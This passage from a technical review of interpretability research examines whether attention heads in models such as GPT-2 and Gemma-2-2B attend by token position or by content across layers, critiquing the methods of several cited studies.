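Vig and Belinkov also recorded which parts of speech each head attends to. The five heads that most favour proper nouns are all in GPT-2's last three layers, while the five that most favour determiners, such as "the", are all in the first four. Position alone is unlikely to produce either preference, so content probably directs some attention in both early and late layers. The kind of content that matters may change with depth.

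Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, report a layer-by-layer result for content in the narrow sense of token identity. They averaged each head's attention from one token type to another, such as from "was" to "October". They then used only these averages to predict how the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens changes from layer to layer.

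In GPT-2, the predictions' cosine similarity with the true averages stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers. The predictions got worse when Adler and colleagues gave every query type the same average attention or spread attention evenly over the key types, and the gap widened with depth.

This fits the claim that content matters more in later layers, but the method is biased towards that result. The prediction for each layer starts from the prediction for the previous layer, so errors accumulate. A simplification that did equal harm in every layer could still look worse in later ones. Simplifying one layer at a time, starting from the true vectors, would be a fairer comparison.

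### Retrieving an item by its place or its content

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and the things they love. They distinguish three ways of finding the answer:

- The positional mechanism finds the item's place in the list, such as the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the word in the question, "Tim", and takes the word paired with it.
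- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, "tea".

To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a list and copied its internal vector at the last token from one run into the other. In one example, the original list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The copied vector comes from the run on the other list, where Ann is second and loves pie, followed by a question about Ann. If the model then answers "jam", it used the position, since jam is second in the original list. "Ale" means it looked for Ann, and "pie" means it followed the pointer.

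In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also built a simple formula that adds up the three mechanisms and compared its predictions with Gemma-2-2B's. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and the columns give the answer's place within its group of three words:

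| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The formula needs position in every column, but which of the two content mechanisms it needs depends on the question.

The layers don't follow the expected order. In layers 12–19 of Gemma-2-2B's 26, the words in the list carry the positional and lexical information the model uses. They carry the reflexive information earlier, in layers 6–12, because the causal mask makes an extra step necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the mask keeps the vector for "Tim" from containing anything about "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a "Tim" marked with "tea". It first has to pass a pointer from "Tim" to the later words.

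Here the model uses content in one way before it uses position, and in the other way at the same time as position. But position here means a group's place in a list, not a distance in tokens, so the model has to work out which words form a group before it can use the group's place. Early heads could use word order to assemble the groups, and middle layers could then use the groups' places, which would be consistent with the findings about early positional heads.

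### Why recent words seem to matter more with depth

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that the importance of the most recent words grows steadily with depth in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. This seems to contradict the idea that position matters mostly in early layers.

They measured importance with layer conductance. The method scales the input up from zero to its actual value and tracks how much each token's vector in a given layer contributes to the score $f$ of the predicted next token:

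$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial a}\,da$$

Here $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $a$ is the scale of the input. They slid a window of ten words along each text, so that the same words appeared in every position. If all positions mattered equally, the last two would have a share of 0.2. Their share was 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers and close to 1 in the last. The share of the first two words peaked early and then settled at a lower level. Shuffling the words of a story hardly changed these profiles.

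The value rises towards 1 because a language model computes the next token from the last position's final vector, so the derivative is zero for every other position in the last layer. Rahimi and colleagues say they expected this result.

A model that directed its attention purely by content would show the same rise. Suppose a head in layer 20 recognises a name eight words back and copies it to the last position. The name's own position matters below layer 20, but above it the last position carries the information, so the recent share rises even though the head found the name by its content. The measure shows where the useful information is in each layer, not what directed attention to it, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for early positional heads.

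### Why the measures can disagree

These methods measure different things: where a head attends, what information a vector contains, and what affects the output.

A large attention weight can have a small effect. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, that token contributes a vector of length 0.09. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Variability and block swaps would both mainly reflect the first token.

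A model can also contain information without using it. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that a decoder with random weights and no position encoding already contains strong positional information, before it has learned to use it. For content, S and colleagues found that their latent vectors kept 99% to 100% of a probe's ability to recognise a story's characters in every layer they measured, from the first to the last. This result doesn't show that all layers use the information equally.

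Early in the training of three Pythia models, Adler and colleagues replaced every head's attention with averages based on token types, and the loss on real text stayed the same. Any other information that attention used at that stage, including position, therefore made no measurable difference to the predictions. These models use RoPE, unlike the one with random weights, but together the two results show that position information can be present in a model without being used.

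The same distinction may explain a disagreement about Gemma-2-2B. Adler and colleagues also looked for heads whose output they could not predict from the token-type averages. They found a cluster of positional heads in GPT-2's early layers but none in Gemma-2-2B, where Urrutia and colleagues found early positional behaviour. Adler and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to RoPE, which keeps absolute position out of the value vectors. Gemma's early heads could therefore attend by position without adding positional information to their output.

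### How general is the pattern?

The evidence for early position attention is fairly good in the models examined so far, but it doesn't establish a rule for all transformers. GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B both show the pattern despite using different position encodings, while Gu and colleagues could move or remove the dominant head by changing the encoding or the task. In models trained on artificial grammars, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) finds that heads and layers favour different distances. After it subtracts the average attention at each distance, the remaining attention is strongest on tokens that end a phrase, so these models use content as well as distance.

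The evidence that content attention is concentrated in late layers is weaker. Heads that follow content seem more common there, but early heads pick out determiners, and Gemma-2-2B uses a content pointer before it uses an item's place in the list. Text length also matters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put more filler sentences between the list items, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became slightly stronger.

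The least settled question is whether the order depends on model size. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and within the Qwen family the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models. But the detailed layer ranges come from Gemma-2-2B, so the similarity across sizes doesn't show that the models' layers use these mechanisms in the same order.
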